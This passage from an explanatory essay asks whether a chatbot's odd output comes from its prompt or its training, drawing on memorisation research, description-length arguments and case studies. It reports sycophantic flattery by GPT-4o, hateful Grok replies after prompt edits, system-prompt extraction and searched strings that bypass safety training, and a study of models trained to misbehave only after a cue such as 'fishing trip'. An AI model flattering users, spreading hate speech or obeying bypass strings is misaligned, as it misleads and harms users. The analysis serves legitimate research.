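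Even a better search may not settle whether a suitable prompt exists. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any text prompt within a length limit makes a given model's answer probable enough, even for one question with one answer. Anyone can quickly check a proposed prompt, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one, or shows that there is none, in every case. The proof uses specially constructed models, and the search may be easier for the models people actually use. Still, producing a suitable prompt proves that one exists, but there is usually no comparable way to prove that none does.

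Yu and colleagues also proved that a text prompt much shorter than the task usually helps little if the model could not do the task without it, because the prompt has little effect on the later part of a long output. This makes it less likely that a brief instruction would lead a base model to reproduce a long, peculiar answer word for word.

All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones behind current chatbots. Larger models may respond better to short natural instructions, but the results don't show how many more sentences such instructions could get them to produce.

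### The size of the context as a measure

If some prompt or other can produce a great many outputs, the length of the shortest one is more informative than the fact that it exists. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turn this length into a score:

adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the output / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly

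"Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression" counts a text from the training data as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it. A prompt that quotes the text and asks the model to repeat it is longer than the text, so it doesn't meet this condition.

An automatic search was run on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. It never found a prompt shorter than its target for any of 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, it found one for almost half of the famous quotations. The success rate for Wikipedia sentences from the training data was between these two results.

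The news sentences are the best comparison for an ordinary new sentence in a chatbot's answer. They suggest that a base model will rarely reproduce such a sentence exactly from a shorter prompt unless it has memorised the sentence. A more defensible claim is that a short instruction would give the sentence an ordinary surprisal, as one of many sentences the model might then write.

A search may miss the shortest prompt, so the ratio it finds is only a lower bound. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the tests with a cruder search and found the same general pattern, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of the first search. A high ratio doesn't always mean memorisation, because a very short prompt such as "Count from 1 to 1000" can also produce a very long output.

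The score depends more on the weights than on the rest of the context. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that adding two tokens to a request for a famous quotation was enough to make the chat version of Llama 2 produce a particular saying about imperfection and madness. When they added a system message forbidding famous quotations, the model refused the plain request, but the search still found a way to produce the saying with nearly as few added tokens.

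They also trained a model to forget some invented facts it had learned. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of the answers exactly, but short prompts still produced a considerable share of them. An output that has become rare after training may therefore still be encoded in the weights and easy to produce with a short prompt.

An analyst could apply the score to the base model and the trained model separately. If a short prompt gets the base model to produce the sentence, the sentence was probably in the original corpus, and later training need not have supplied it. If a short prompt works only on the trained model, later training is the more likely source. A small difference between the two scores is weak evidence, because the search may have done worse on one of the models.

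Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, measures the size of learned prompts instead. His "conditional distance" is the smallest number of learned vectors that brings a model's error on a task down to a chosen threshold:

C = min { n : L(n) ≤ T }

Here L(n) is the error with n vectors and T is the threshold. A behaviour is close to what the model already does if it needs one vector, and far from it if it needs hundreds.

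In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the error on repeating a single token fell from 19.8 with no prompt to 0.158 with one vector and 0.0003 with four. On chess, by contrast, a smaller Pythia model kept improving up to 1,024 vectors but still had difficulty writing legal moves. Nordby suspects that the vectors mostly improved superficial features such as the format of the moves.

Nordby also tried to make the chat version of TinyLlama, a small open model, predict ordinary web text as well as the base version did. Without a prompt, the chat version's average error was 0.0245 higher than the base version's. With a prompt of 64 learned vectors for each version, the gap shrank to 0.0087. He takes this as support for the view that later training is often shallow enough for an input alone to undo. But the chat version still slipped into dialogue far more often than the base version, and average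 error on web text is a poor measure of how a chatbot behaves.

Nordby had limited computing power, so most of his runs stopped before the vectors had settled. In a path-finding task, the 410-million-weight model did slightly worse with 64 vectors than with 16. So the measured distance depends partly on how well the fitting went.

### Why a learned prompt is closer to training

Nordby's method does not change the model's weights, which he considers an advantage because changing them might add abilities the model did not have. That is a good reason to use learned prompts to find out what a model can do, but they are less useful for finding out where an output came from.

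A learned prompt is a set of vectors that researchers fit by gradient descent, the method that also trains the model's weights. They choose a target output and adjust the vectors step by step until the model produces it. This is much like selection, except that the favoured behaviour ends up in the prompt instead of the weights. A user who can only type text cannot send these vectors to the model.

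A vector can also hold far more than a word. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers has room for 32,768 bits, whereas a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) shows that models can use some of this room, though far from all of it. The record for one vector was 1,568 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. If a single learned vector makes a base model write a 20-token sentence, the vector may contain the sentence, so a distance of one vector can't be compared with a prompt of one word.

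### Natural and artificial contexts

A natural context is one that might have come from a user, developer or document, such as a request for a fairy tale or a system message that asks for playful language. An artificial context is one that hardly anyone would write without a search, such as a string of unrelated word fragments. Automatic searches often find artificial contexts because they usually maximize the output's probability without measuring whether the prompt makes sense.

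As an invented example, suppose the record of the conversation that produced the 80-bit sentence is lost. The analyst tries several contexts on the base model. The user's question alone leaves the sentence at 80 bits, and a system message asking for playful language lowers it to 34. An automatic search finds a meaningless string of 12 tokens that lowers it to 3, but the string is a much worse explanation than the system message. A context can cause an output only if the model received it. Developers do ask for playful language, but the chance that anyone sent that exact string is negligible. A full comparison would add each context's own improbability, in bits, to that of the sentence given the context.

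If a meaningless string makes the base model write the sentence, the claim that it could never do so is false. The string might also be the real cause, since people use strings found by automated search to bypass a chatbot's safety training. If such a string appears in the record, it is part of the actual context, and the analyst should include it when scoring the output.

A user may well paste in a sentence and ask the model to repeat it, and this would make almost any short output probable. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) compares such prompts to finding a message in the length of a toothpick, where people can find any message they like if they may choose the point to measure, the unit and the code that turns the length into English. The message comes from their choices, just as the repeated sentence comes from the prompt. Even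 with a free choice of prompt, some continuations are impossible if the program discards improbable tokens. An explanation that relies on a prompt containing the output therefore needs evidence that someone sent that prompt.

Long contexts need similar caution. Yu and colleagues proved that when a text prompt is much longer than the task, the model will probably take its answer straight from the prompt and give that same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. The analyst can check for this by keeping the proposed context and changing the user's question. If the goblin sentence also appears in answers about cooking, the context probably contains the sentence in some form and does little to explain why it appeared in an answer about software.

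Rewording the context is a useful test here, as it was with neutral contexts. If replacing a few words with synonyms removes the effect, the context probably works only because of its particular wording, which the user would have had to choose by chance.

For a habit such as mentioning goblins, the analyst can sample natural prompts instead of looking for the best one. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, worked out how many samples this takes. They sort outputs into N categories and ignore any category that turns up with a probability below p. To see all the others at least once with confidence 1 − δ, the number of samples has to be at least

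m = max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

With two categories (a goblin or no goblin), p at 1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives 368 samples. If the base model answers 368 randomly chosen prompts without a goblin, goblins probably appear in fewer than 1% of its answers to prompts of that kind. You can use the formula without knowing how the model works. Cheng and colleagues used it to study how well prompts could control properties of a model's output in a dialogue, and found that control was fragile and varied greatly with the set-up.

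If an outcome never appears, they describe it as unreachable with high probability, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of prompt in the sample. If the 368 prompts were plain questions about software, the result would not apply to the same questions asked under the Nerdy instructions. The analyst should therefore include the system messages the developer is known to have used, and report the results for each separately.

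## Why a context proposed afterwards is hard to refute

Suppose someone reads the 80-bit sentence and argues that the base model would also have written it in some context. This is very hard to refute because the person chooses the context after seeing the sentence and doesn't have to show that the model ever received it. If one context fails, another may work. A prompt that quotes the sentence and asks the model to repeat it will nearly always work, so someone could make the same argument about almost any sentence, including one that training strongly favoured.

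Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that an earlier definition of memorisation had this weakness, because it counted a training text as memorised if any prompt could make the model produce it.

Automatic searches for short prompts have a similar freedom. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token carries 16 bits, so a four-token prompt carries 64. That is 48 bits more than the single token the prompt has to produce, or about 280 trillion prompts for every possible target. Real models don't spread prompts evenly over targets, so a search can still fail. But with so many prompts available, it is not very surprising that Bhargava and colleagues could make some of a model's least likely next tokens the most likely by using prompts of four tokens or fewer.

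### When a good fit counts as evidence

Statisticians who work on data compression know this problem well. A probability distribution can serve as a code that spends −log₂ P(y) bits on each output y, so the surprisal of a sentence is also the length of its description. The minimum description length (MDL) principle prefers the hypothesis H that gives the data D the shortest total description:

total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

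L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. Without the first term, the most flexible hypothesis would usually score best. For example, a polynomial of high enough degree can pass exactly through any set of points, but it will often predict new points badly.

In *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, Peter Grünwald notes that anyone who has seen a string of bits can design a code that represents it as "1". Such a code is no evidence of a pattern, because the designer could have done the same for any other string. A code chosen before a fair coin is flipped has less than a one in a million chance of shortening the resulting string by more than 20 bits.

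Bloem and de Rooij (2018), in *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis*, use a general form of this result, the no-hypercompression inequality. If P₀ really produced the output, then for any code L chosen before anyone saw it,

P₀( −log₂ P₀(y) − L(y) ≥ k ) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ

An output that saves at least k bits has a probability P₀(y) of at most 2⁻ᵏ × 2^(−L(y)). The terms 2^(−L(y)) of a usable code add up to at most 1, so the total probability of all such outputs is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

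*Safe Testing* (2019) describes how two researchers compressed the output of standard random number generators with ordinary programs such as zip. Zip's designers had never seen those bits, so its ability to shorten them substantially was good evidence that the bits weren't random.

A logged context has the same advantage as zip, since nobody chose it to fit the output. In the four-cell example, the actual context lowers the sentence's surprisal under the base model from 80 bits to 30. If the base model had written the sentence in the neutral context, the probability of saving 50 bits or more would have been at most 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The claim that a logged context explains the sentence is therefore testable, because the saving could have been zero.

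As with Dembski's method of elimination, rejecting the base model in the neutral context doesn't rule out a contribution from training, so the analyst still needs the trained model's scores.

### What an unrecorded context costs

If nobody recorded the context, the base model's probability for the sentence is an average over all the contexts it might have received:

P(y) = Σ_c p(c) × P(y | c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the model received context c. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every context c

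−log₂ P(y) ≤ −log₂ p(c) − log₂ P(y | c)

We therefore have to subtract a proposed context's own surprisal, −log₂ p(c), from the amount by which it lowers the sentence's surprisal. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone proposes a context that lowers the sentence's surprisal from 80 bits to 30, as the actual context did. Whether this is a good explanation depends on how the person chose the context.

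| Source of the context | Cost of the context | Sentence in that context | Total | Compared with 80 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 8 contexts listed beforehand | 3 bits | 30 bits | 33 bits | gains 47 |
| Ten tokens of natural text, at 4 bits each | 40 bits | 30 bits | 70 bits | gains 10 |
| Ten free tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 | 160 bits | 30 bits | 190 bits | loses 110 |

The measured surprisals are the same in every row, and only the probability of the context changes. If we count zero bits for the neutral context, a gain of 47 bits makes the proposed context about 140 trillion times more plausible than the neutral one as the source of the sentence, and a gain of 10 bits makes it about 1,000 times more plausible. In the last row, the neutral context is the far better explanation, even though the sentence is improbable in it.

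The formula also penalizes prompts that quote the sentence. Such a prompt might reduce the sentence's surprisal to only 1 or 2 bits, but the quotation itself adds about 80 bits, and the request to repeat it adds a few more. The total is more than 80 bits, so the proposal is no improvement. Schwarzschild and colleagues' rule that the prompt must be shorter than the text is a simpler version of this penalty, measured in tokens instead of bits.

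The number of bits needed to specify a context depends on how often it occurs, which may have little to do with its length. A 500-word system message takes almost no bits if the developer sends it with every conversation. If 1 in 1,024 conversations used the Nerdy instructions (an invented figure), specifying them would take 10 bits, however many words they contained. An analyst without records of how often a prompt occurs can use a language model to estimate how natural it is, as in the second row of the table. However, a base model's estimate reflects how often its training corpus contained similar text, and users may write quite differently to chatbots.

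Counting only one context can also penalize the prompt explanation too heavily, because many contexts may have the same effect. Suppose there are 1,024 ways to word a request for a playful answer, each with a probability of 2^-40 (40 bits), and the sentence has a probability of 2^-30 (30 bits) after any of them. Together the requests are 1,024 times as probable as any one of them, so they add 30 bits instead of 40, and the gain over the neutral context rises from 10 bits to 20.

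This is why the claim is easier to support than to refute. A single context that is fairly probable itself and makes the output probable is enough to put an upper limit on the base model's total surprisal. To refute the claim, an analyst would have to show that all the untried contexts together contribute very little probability. Bloem and de Rooij describe the same asymmetry for graphs (networks of points and links). An analyst can score the hypothesis they want to support using any one of several descriptions of the data, since this can only understate how well it does. But for the hypothesis they want to reject, they need the full probability it gives the data, which may be very hard to compute.

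### The prior over contexts

The probabilities p(c) form a prior over contexts, which is an assumption of the analysis. One output can't settle what that prior should be, because scoring the sentence gives its probability in each context but not how often users or developers supply that context. Grünwald raises the same difficulty for MDL in general, since a hypothesis can have a long description in one code and a short one in another, and the verdict could therefore be arbitrary. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes the link to priors explicit, since giving some hypotheses shorter descriptions amounts to treating them as more probable.

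The claim "Some context makes this sentence probable" doesn't specify a prior. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that determining a code takes a single probability distribution rather than a family of them. Anyone who quotes the surprisal under the best-fitting context is using knowledge of the sentence that nobody had before it appeared.

One response is to charge the whole family for its flexibility. Grünwald gives an example from psychology, where two formulas describe how bright a light seems at different intensities. Both have two adjustable constants. Researchers generated many small samples from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens' formula fitted better in 67% of cases, although it had not generated any of the data. Modern versions of MDL correct for this by adding a penalty for how well a family could have fitted other data. For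 a family of contexts, the penalty is

log₂ Σ_y max_c P(y | c)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs, and each output gets its probability in the context that suits it best. With only eight contexts, the sum can't exceed 8, so the penalty is at most 3 bits. If the family includes a prompt that quotes each possible output, and copying always works, every output has a probability close to 1. There are 2³²⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens with this vocabulary, so the penalty is about 320 bits, four times the sentence's surprisal in the neutral context. A claim that would fit every possible output equally well thus gets no credit for fitting this one.

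This penalty removes the need to weight the contexts within a family, but someone still has to choose the family. Grünwald also warns that the simple theory covers only a limited class of problems.

Sometimes the weights assigned to the contexts don't affect the conclusion. Bloem and de Rooij show that a test can reject a whole set of hypotheses at once by giving each its most favourable score, with no penalty for its adjustable parts. An analyst could likewise score the sentence in each of the eight listed contexts, with no penalty for choosing the best one. If the sentence took 70 bits under the base model in the best of them, and 50 bits under the trained model in a neutral context, the trained model would have an advantage of at least 20 bits under any weighting of those eight, though a context outside the list could still reduce that gap.

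### The reference class problem

Choosing a neutral context or a prior over contexts is a form of what philosophers call the reference class problem. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. These classes have different death rates, and the data don't determine which rate to use for this person. Similarly, an answer that mentions a goblin belongs to the classes of all chatbot answers, answers about software and answers written under the Nerdy instructions. It may be very improbable in the first two classes but fairly ordinary in the third.

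The reference class problem is best known as an objection to defining probability as frequency, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts of probability have their own versions of it. He suggests treating conditional probability as basic, so that every probability needs a stated condition. We could then no longer speak of "the" probability of a sentence, but the analyst would still have to choose the condition.

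Mortality records give rates only for groups of people, but an analyst with a language model's weights and the full context can compute the model's exact probability for a particular sentence. The reference class problem still arises when the context is missing or when the analyst needs a neutral context for comparison.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. By analogy, we could learn from thousands of goblin answers with logged contexts which kinds of context matter, but we couldn't use them to identify the missing context behind one screenshot.

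### Measuring prompts and training in the same units

A recent study puts prices on both prompts and training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, examine the idea that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in its original training, and that later training only brings this knowledge out. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it has access to the model's weights:

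C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of program P : score of P with weights θ ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ is the required score and θ is the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, examples for further training or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. Each prompt or training example adds its surprisal under the model itself to the program's length, and each adapter weight usually adds 16 bits. The measure includes the program's full length but not the search that found it.

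Without adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The shortest effective programs mostly used prompts, medium-sized ones trained the model on examples, and the longest ones stored adapters. These results support the view that a short context can elicit much behaviour that a base model seldom shows unprompted.

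Later training further reduced the program length needed for good performance. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on the mathematics problems. For the fully trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. This may be partly because the later training included material from the same set of problems.

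As with searches for prompts, the results are only upper limits, because a shorter program may exist and no general method can find the shortest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found no principled cutoff for how short a program must be to call an adaptation superficial, so they report the best score for a range of program lengths.

The choice of code matters here too. They don't count the code in Python's software libraries, and they admit that someone could abuse this rule by putting an entire solution into a library. In theory, switching to another programming language changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the task. That amount makes little difference to programs of millions of bits, but it can be far larger than the figure for a single sentence. The Python script for the prompting methods took 3,704 bits, about 46 times the surprisal of the 80-bit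 sentence. So the method is much better suited to tasks and habits than to one odd output.

### The same objection applies to selection

A reward invented afterwards is as unconstrained as an invented context. For almost any output, the reversed formula for reinforcement learning gives a reward that would make it probable. In the extreme case, a large reward for writing exactly this sentence would make the trained model almost certain to write it. But describing that reward requires quoting the sentence, which takes about 80 bits, so the explanation saves no bits, as with the prompt that quotes it.

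The same accounting applies to less contrived rewards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers are known to use 16 kinds of reward, and that after training with one of them, a reward for playful language, the sentence would have a surprisal of 50 bits in a neutral context. Specifying that reward takes 4 bits if all 16 are equally likely, so the total is 54 bits. This is lower than the 70 bits for the context of ten natural tokens, but higher than the 33 bits for the context from the short list. If the reward is instead an elaborate one that takes 40 bits to describe, the total is 90 bits, which is worse than having no explanation.

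It may be even easier to invent an explanation based on training than one based on a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on a set of observations can give a model far more evidence than would fit in a prompt. A proposed reward is also harder to check, because someone has to train a model with it, whereas anyone with the base model can try a proposed context in seconds. Even a known reward may not determine what the model learned, as the earlier example of helpfulness showed.

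Those who suspect training can also choose the comparison to suit their case. Bloem and de Rooij explain that an analyst may try many patterns against one null hypothesis, as long as the length of each pattern's description is counted, but that trying several null hypotheses requires a correction. If an analyst scores the sentence in 20 neutral contexts and reports only the one where it is least probable, the excess surprisal will be misleadingly large.

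Explaining an output by its context can be well defended against the charge of being ad hoc. Every output has a context, and commercial chatbots often run with system messages that users can't see. Proposing such a message is reasonable when the developer is known to use them, and there may be only a few plausible candidates. Many different requests can also have the same effect, so a context that seems improbable on its own may belong to a large and fairly common group.

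The best defence of selection is that the weights certainly changed before the output existed. If both checkpoints are available, an analyst can measure the change without naming any reward. In the four-cell example, training lowers the sentence's surprisal by 30 bits in the neutral context, and nobody fitted the trained weights to the sentence after reading it. A recorded checkpoint, like a logged context, therefore incurs no extra penalty. The penalty applies when someone also names the particular preference that caused the change, or when the trained model's probabilities are unavailable.

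Conditioning is therefore the stronger explanation if contexts that favour the sentence are common, and selection is stronger if training favoured something close to it.

### Assumptions that protect a claim

Even a definite claim can survive a failed test. If a proposed system message doesn't make the sentence more probable under the base model, its defender can reply that the chat format was wrong, or that the real conversation contained another document. If the trained model doesn't favour the sentence in a neutral context, someone who blames training can reply that the habit appears only after certain prompts. Each reply might be true. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. A prediction always rests on a hypothesis together with other assumptions, so when the prediction fails, logic alone doesn't show which of them is false.

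The analyst can reduce this problem by holding the other assumptions constant. Bloem and de Rooij do this when testing whether a tightly linked group of points in a graph is a real pattern. A description that mentions the group might be shorter only because it stores all the other links more efficiently. They therefore use the same code for the rest of the graph whether or not the description mentions the group, so that any saving comes from the group. For language models, the analyst should use the same checkpoint, tokeniser and chat format in both contexts and change only the words under suspicion. Scoring unrelated sentences in the proposed context also helps. If they gain 50 bits too, the context has probably fixed a formatting problem and doesn't explain this sentence in particular.

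### How to make either claim refutable

Neither explanation is unfalsifiable in itself. Each becomes testable when its defenders commit themselves in advance:

- They should fix the contexts, or the suspected reward, before scoring anything. Developers can go further, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, by asking people how probable it is that an output has a stated property and using the logarithm of the answer as the reward. It is then clearer in advance what the training is meant to favour.
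- They should predict new outputs. The sentence that prompted the explanation can't also serve as an independent test of it.
- They should report results for every context they tried, including those where the effect was small or absent.
- They should say which result would count against them, and which changes to the other assumptions they would accept afterwards.

In the goblin example, to use invented figures, a defender of the prompt might predict that the base model, given the Nerdy instructions, will mention a goblin in at least 5% of new answers about software. If that were true, 100 answers in a row without a goblin would occur only about 0.6% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the prediction. Someone who blames training might predict that the trained model, given plain instructions, will mention goblins in at least 8 of every 1,024 answers, compared with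 1 in 1,024 for the base model. If that were true, the chance of finding goblins in at most one of 1,000 answers would be about 0.4%. Both predictions could succeed, since the prompt and training can each contribute, and both could fail.

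## Fourth step: trace the cause through prompts and training records

If someone explains an output after the fact by proposing a context or a reward that caused it, the explanation is hard to refute by argument. But a developer with the prompts, checkpoints and training data can often test it by changing the suspected cause and measuring whether the output becomes rarer.

The easiest test is to delete the suspected prompt and ask the same questions again. A change in the output wouldn't rule out training as a cause, since training may have taught the model to respond to that prompt.

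To find out when a behaviour arose, the developer can run the same prompts through checkpoints saved during training. If the behaviour becomes much more common between two checkpoints, the developer can narrow the search to the training between them. The reward records may then help explain the increase. If answers with a goblin scored higher than other answers to the same task, training pushed the model towards goblins. However, if goblins mostly turn up in playful prose, the reward may have favoured that style rather than the word itself. The developer can check this by replacing "goblin" with another noun and scoring the answer again.

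The most convincing test is to train the model twice from the same checkpoint, once with the suspected reward or data and once without. This is also the most expensive test, and each version needs several runs because two runs can differ by chance.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI investigated its models' goblin mentions by tracking them through training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and examining which outputs its rewards favoured. The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar and the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find this especially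 alarming.

Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining third, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a fashion from the internet would have spread more evenly.

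Such a large ratio suggests that the Nerdy instructions conditioned the outputs. But users chose the setting themselves, and people who like a nerdy chatbot may ask about fantasy games more often, or play along when it mentions a goblin. Asking identical questions with and without the instructions would remove this confound.

OpenAI next suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. With a weak KL penalty, even a small advantage could have had a large effect.

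The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it could not directly explain goblins in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often answers mentioned goblins with and without the instructions as training progressed, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented figures, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of answers with the instructions and from 0.01% to 0.04% without them, training would have made goblins four times as common in both contexts, an increase of 2 bits. The instructions would have made them 100 times as common both before and after training, so the interaction in the four-cell comparison would be about zero. A strong effect of the prompt is therefore compatible with training that made goblins more common in all contexts.

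OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to other conversations. It describes a loop in which the model's rewarded outputs, goblins included, became demonstrations for later training, which made goblins more likely still. A search of the demonstration data for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

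Some other part of the training could also have caused the parallel rise by making goblins more likely in every conversation. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would have tested this, but OpenAI reports no such run. It also doesn't report how probable a goblin was under the base model, with or without the Nerdy instructions. The account is the company's own, and outsiders can't inspect the rewards. OpenAI's fix included several changes, so if later models mention fewer goblins, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

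One of the changes, retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March, was in effect a removal test. If responses to former Nerdy users then mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions should have fallen by about two-thirds. OpenAI reports a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking and attributes it to the retirement. Mentions later rose with GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy instructions. This is strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on those instructions.

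Outsiders can test the instruction's effect because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without its instruction against mentioning goblins. The weights are the same either way, so comparing answers with and without the instruction would show how many mentions of goblins it suppresses.

### GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's outbursts

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise users excessively, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The system message was apparently not the cause, though within days outsiders had evidence that made it a plausible one. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI soon wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects. Someone extracted the messages from before and after the first fix, and Willison (2025) set them side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and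 current system prompts*. The old one included the line "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

In an update to his post, Willison reported that OpenAI had denied the "vibe" line was the cause. He added that other observers said the line had been in the prompt for much longer. If those observers were right, the line alone can't explain why the flattery began in late April, although the updated model may have responded to it more strongly than its predecessor.

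OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery to several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which is part of the context, made the flattery worse.

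OpenAI first tried a new system message, introduced late on Sunday 27 April, which reduced much of the harm. As with the instruction against goblins, its success was not evidence that the old prompt had caused the problem. The next day the company began to restore the previous model. This was a better test of whether the update had caused the problem, but it undid all the changes to the model at once, so it couldn't show whether the thumbs ratings mattered most. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy, so it probably couldn't follow the behaviour from one candidate model to the next.

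The evidence points to the prompt as the cause of Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, xAI said that an unauthorised change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law reported that the change had bypassed the company's code review. Grok kept raising the subject for a few hours that day. The timing fits an edit to a system message, which can affect every new conversation at once and be reversed just as quickly. But timing alone doesn't prove that the prompt was the cause, because a company can also swap one model for another overnight.

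Grok's system prompts have since appeared on GitHub (The Decoder, 2025), but outsiders can't use them to confirm what the prompt said on the morning of 14 May. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and xAI had not clarified whether the same edit caused that answer. Finding the cause of one odd output doesn't necessarily explain others from the same period.

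NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes an episode two months later. A statement from the @grok account, which Willison quotes, later described ablations, or tests that delete parts of a prompt to see which ones matter. These tests identified three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The statement did not report how often the behavior occurred with and without each line.

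Even when an ablation shows that a line in the prompt is necessary for an output, the output may also depend on the weights. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that Grok's toxic output didn't surprise him, because developers initially train these models on unfiltered online data. In his view, the changes to Grok seemed to have made it more likely to reproduce toxic content. The same instructions might have had a less harmful effect on a model trained differently.

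Grok 4, a newer version, soon produced the same name, this time because of text it had retrieved. According to an xAI statement that Willison also quotes, when users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". To fix this, xAI instructed the model not to rely on outside sources about its own identity.

### A document recovered from Claude

Text that seems to come from a hidden prompt can also come from training. In late 2025 Richard Weiss asked Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, for its system message. The reply mentioned several supposed documents, including one called "soul_overview". When Weiss asked for that one, the model wrote out a long account of its values and conduct, according to Gizmodo.

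Earlier Claude models had made up sections of their system messages, so Weiss regenerated the response ten times to check whether this text was also invented. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that the only difference he found was one missing parenthetical remark.

A model that improvises rarely repeats itself so closely. If each token had a probability of 99%, a particular passage of 1,000 tokens would come out word for word only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the repetition means that the model was almost certain of nearly every token. But a model can also repeat itself without any source document, because the temperature is low or because training has narrowed its outputs. An analyst also can't tell from repetition whether a text is in the weights or in a hidden part of the context.

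Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, settled the question by writing that the text was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it", including in supervised learning (training on demonstrations). She added that most of the extracted versions were pretty faithful to the original. Anthropic published the full document in January 2026. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude's new constitution* that the document, at over 35,000 tokens, was more than ten times as long as the published Opus 4.5 system prompt. The published prompt was therefore far too short to contain the 14,000 tokens that Weiss had recovered.

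Askell confirmed that Claude was trained on the document, which explains how the model could recite it. Finding out which of Claude's habits came from the document would require comparing Claude with a model trained without it.

### What outsiders can learn by sampling

Like Weiss, most outsiders have only the outputs. With enough samples, they can measure how often a behaviour occurs under any prompt they can write, and how the rate changes when they add or remove text. They can date a sudden change by repeating the test every week. If the developer offers access without a system message, they can also check whether the behaviour appears in answers to a bare question. But they can't tell from the rates which stage of training or which reward produced a habit, because different training histories can lead to the same rates. A trained habit may also look exactly like the effect of a hidden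 system message that outsiders can't turn off.

It is even harder to show that a model lacks a habit. Even if the habit is absent from a hundred answers, its true rate could be as high as about 3%, and it may need a cue that the outsider hasn't thought of. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models whose misbehavior depends on a cue. They used emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave much more widely. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when they told it that they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said "fishing trip" instead.

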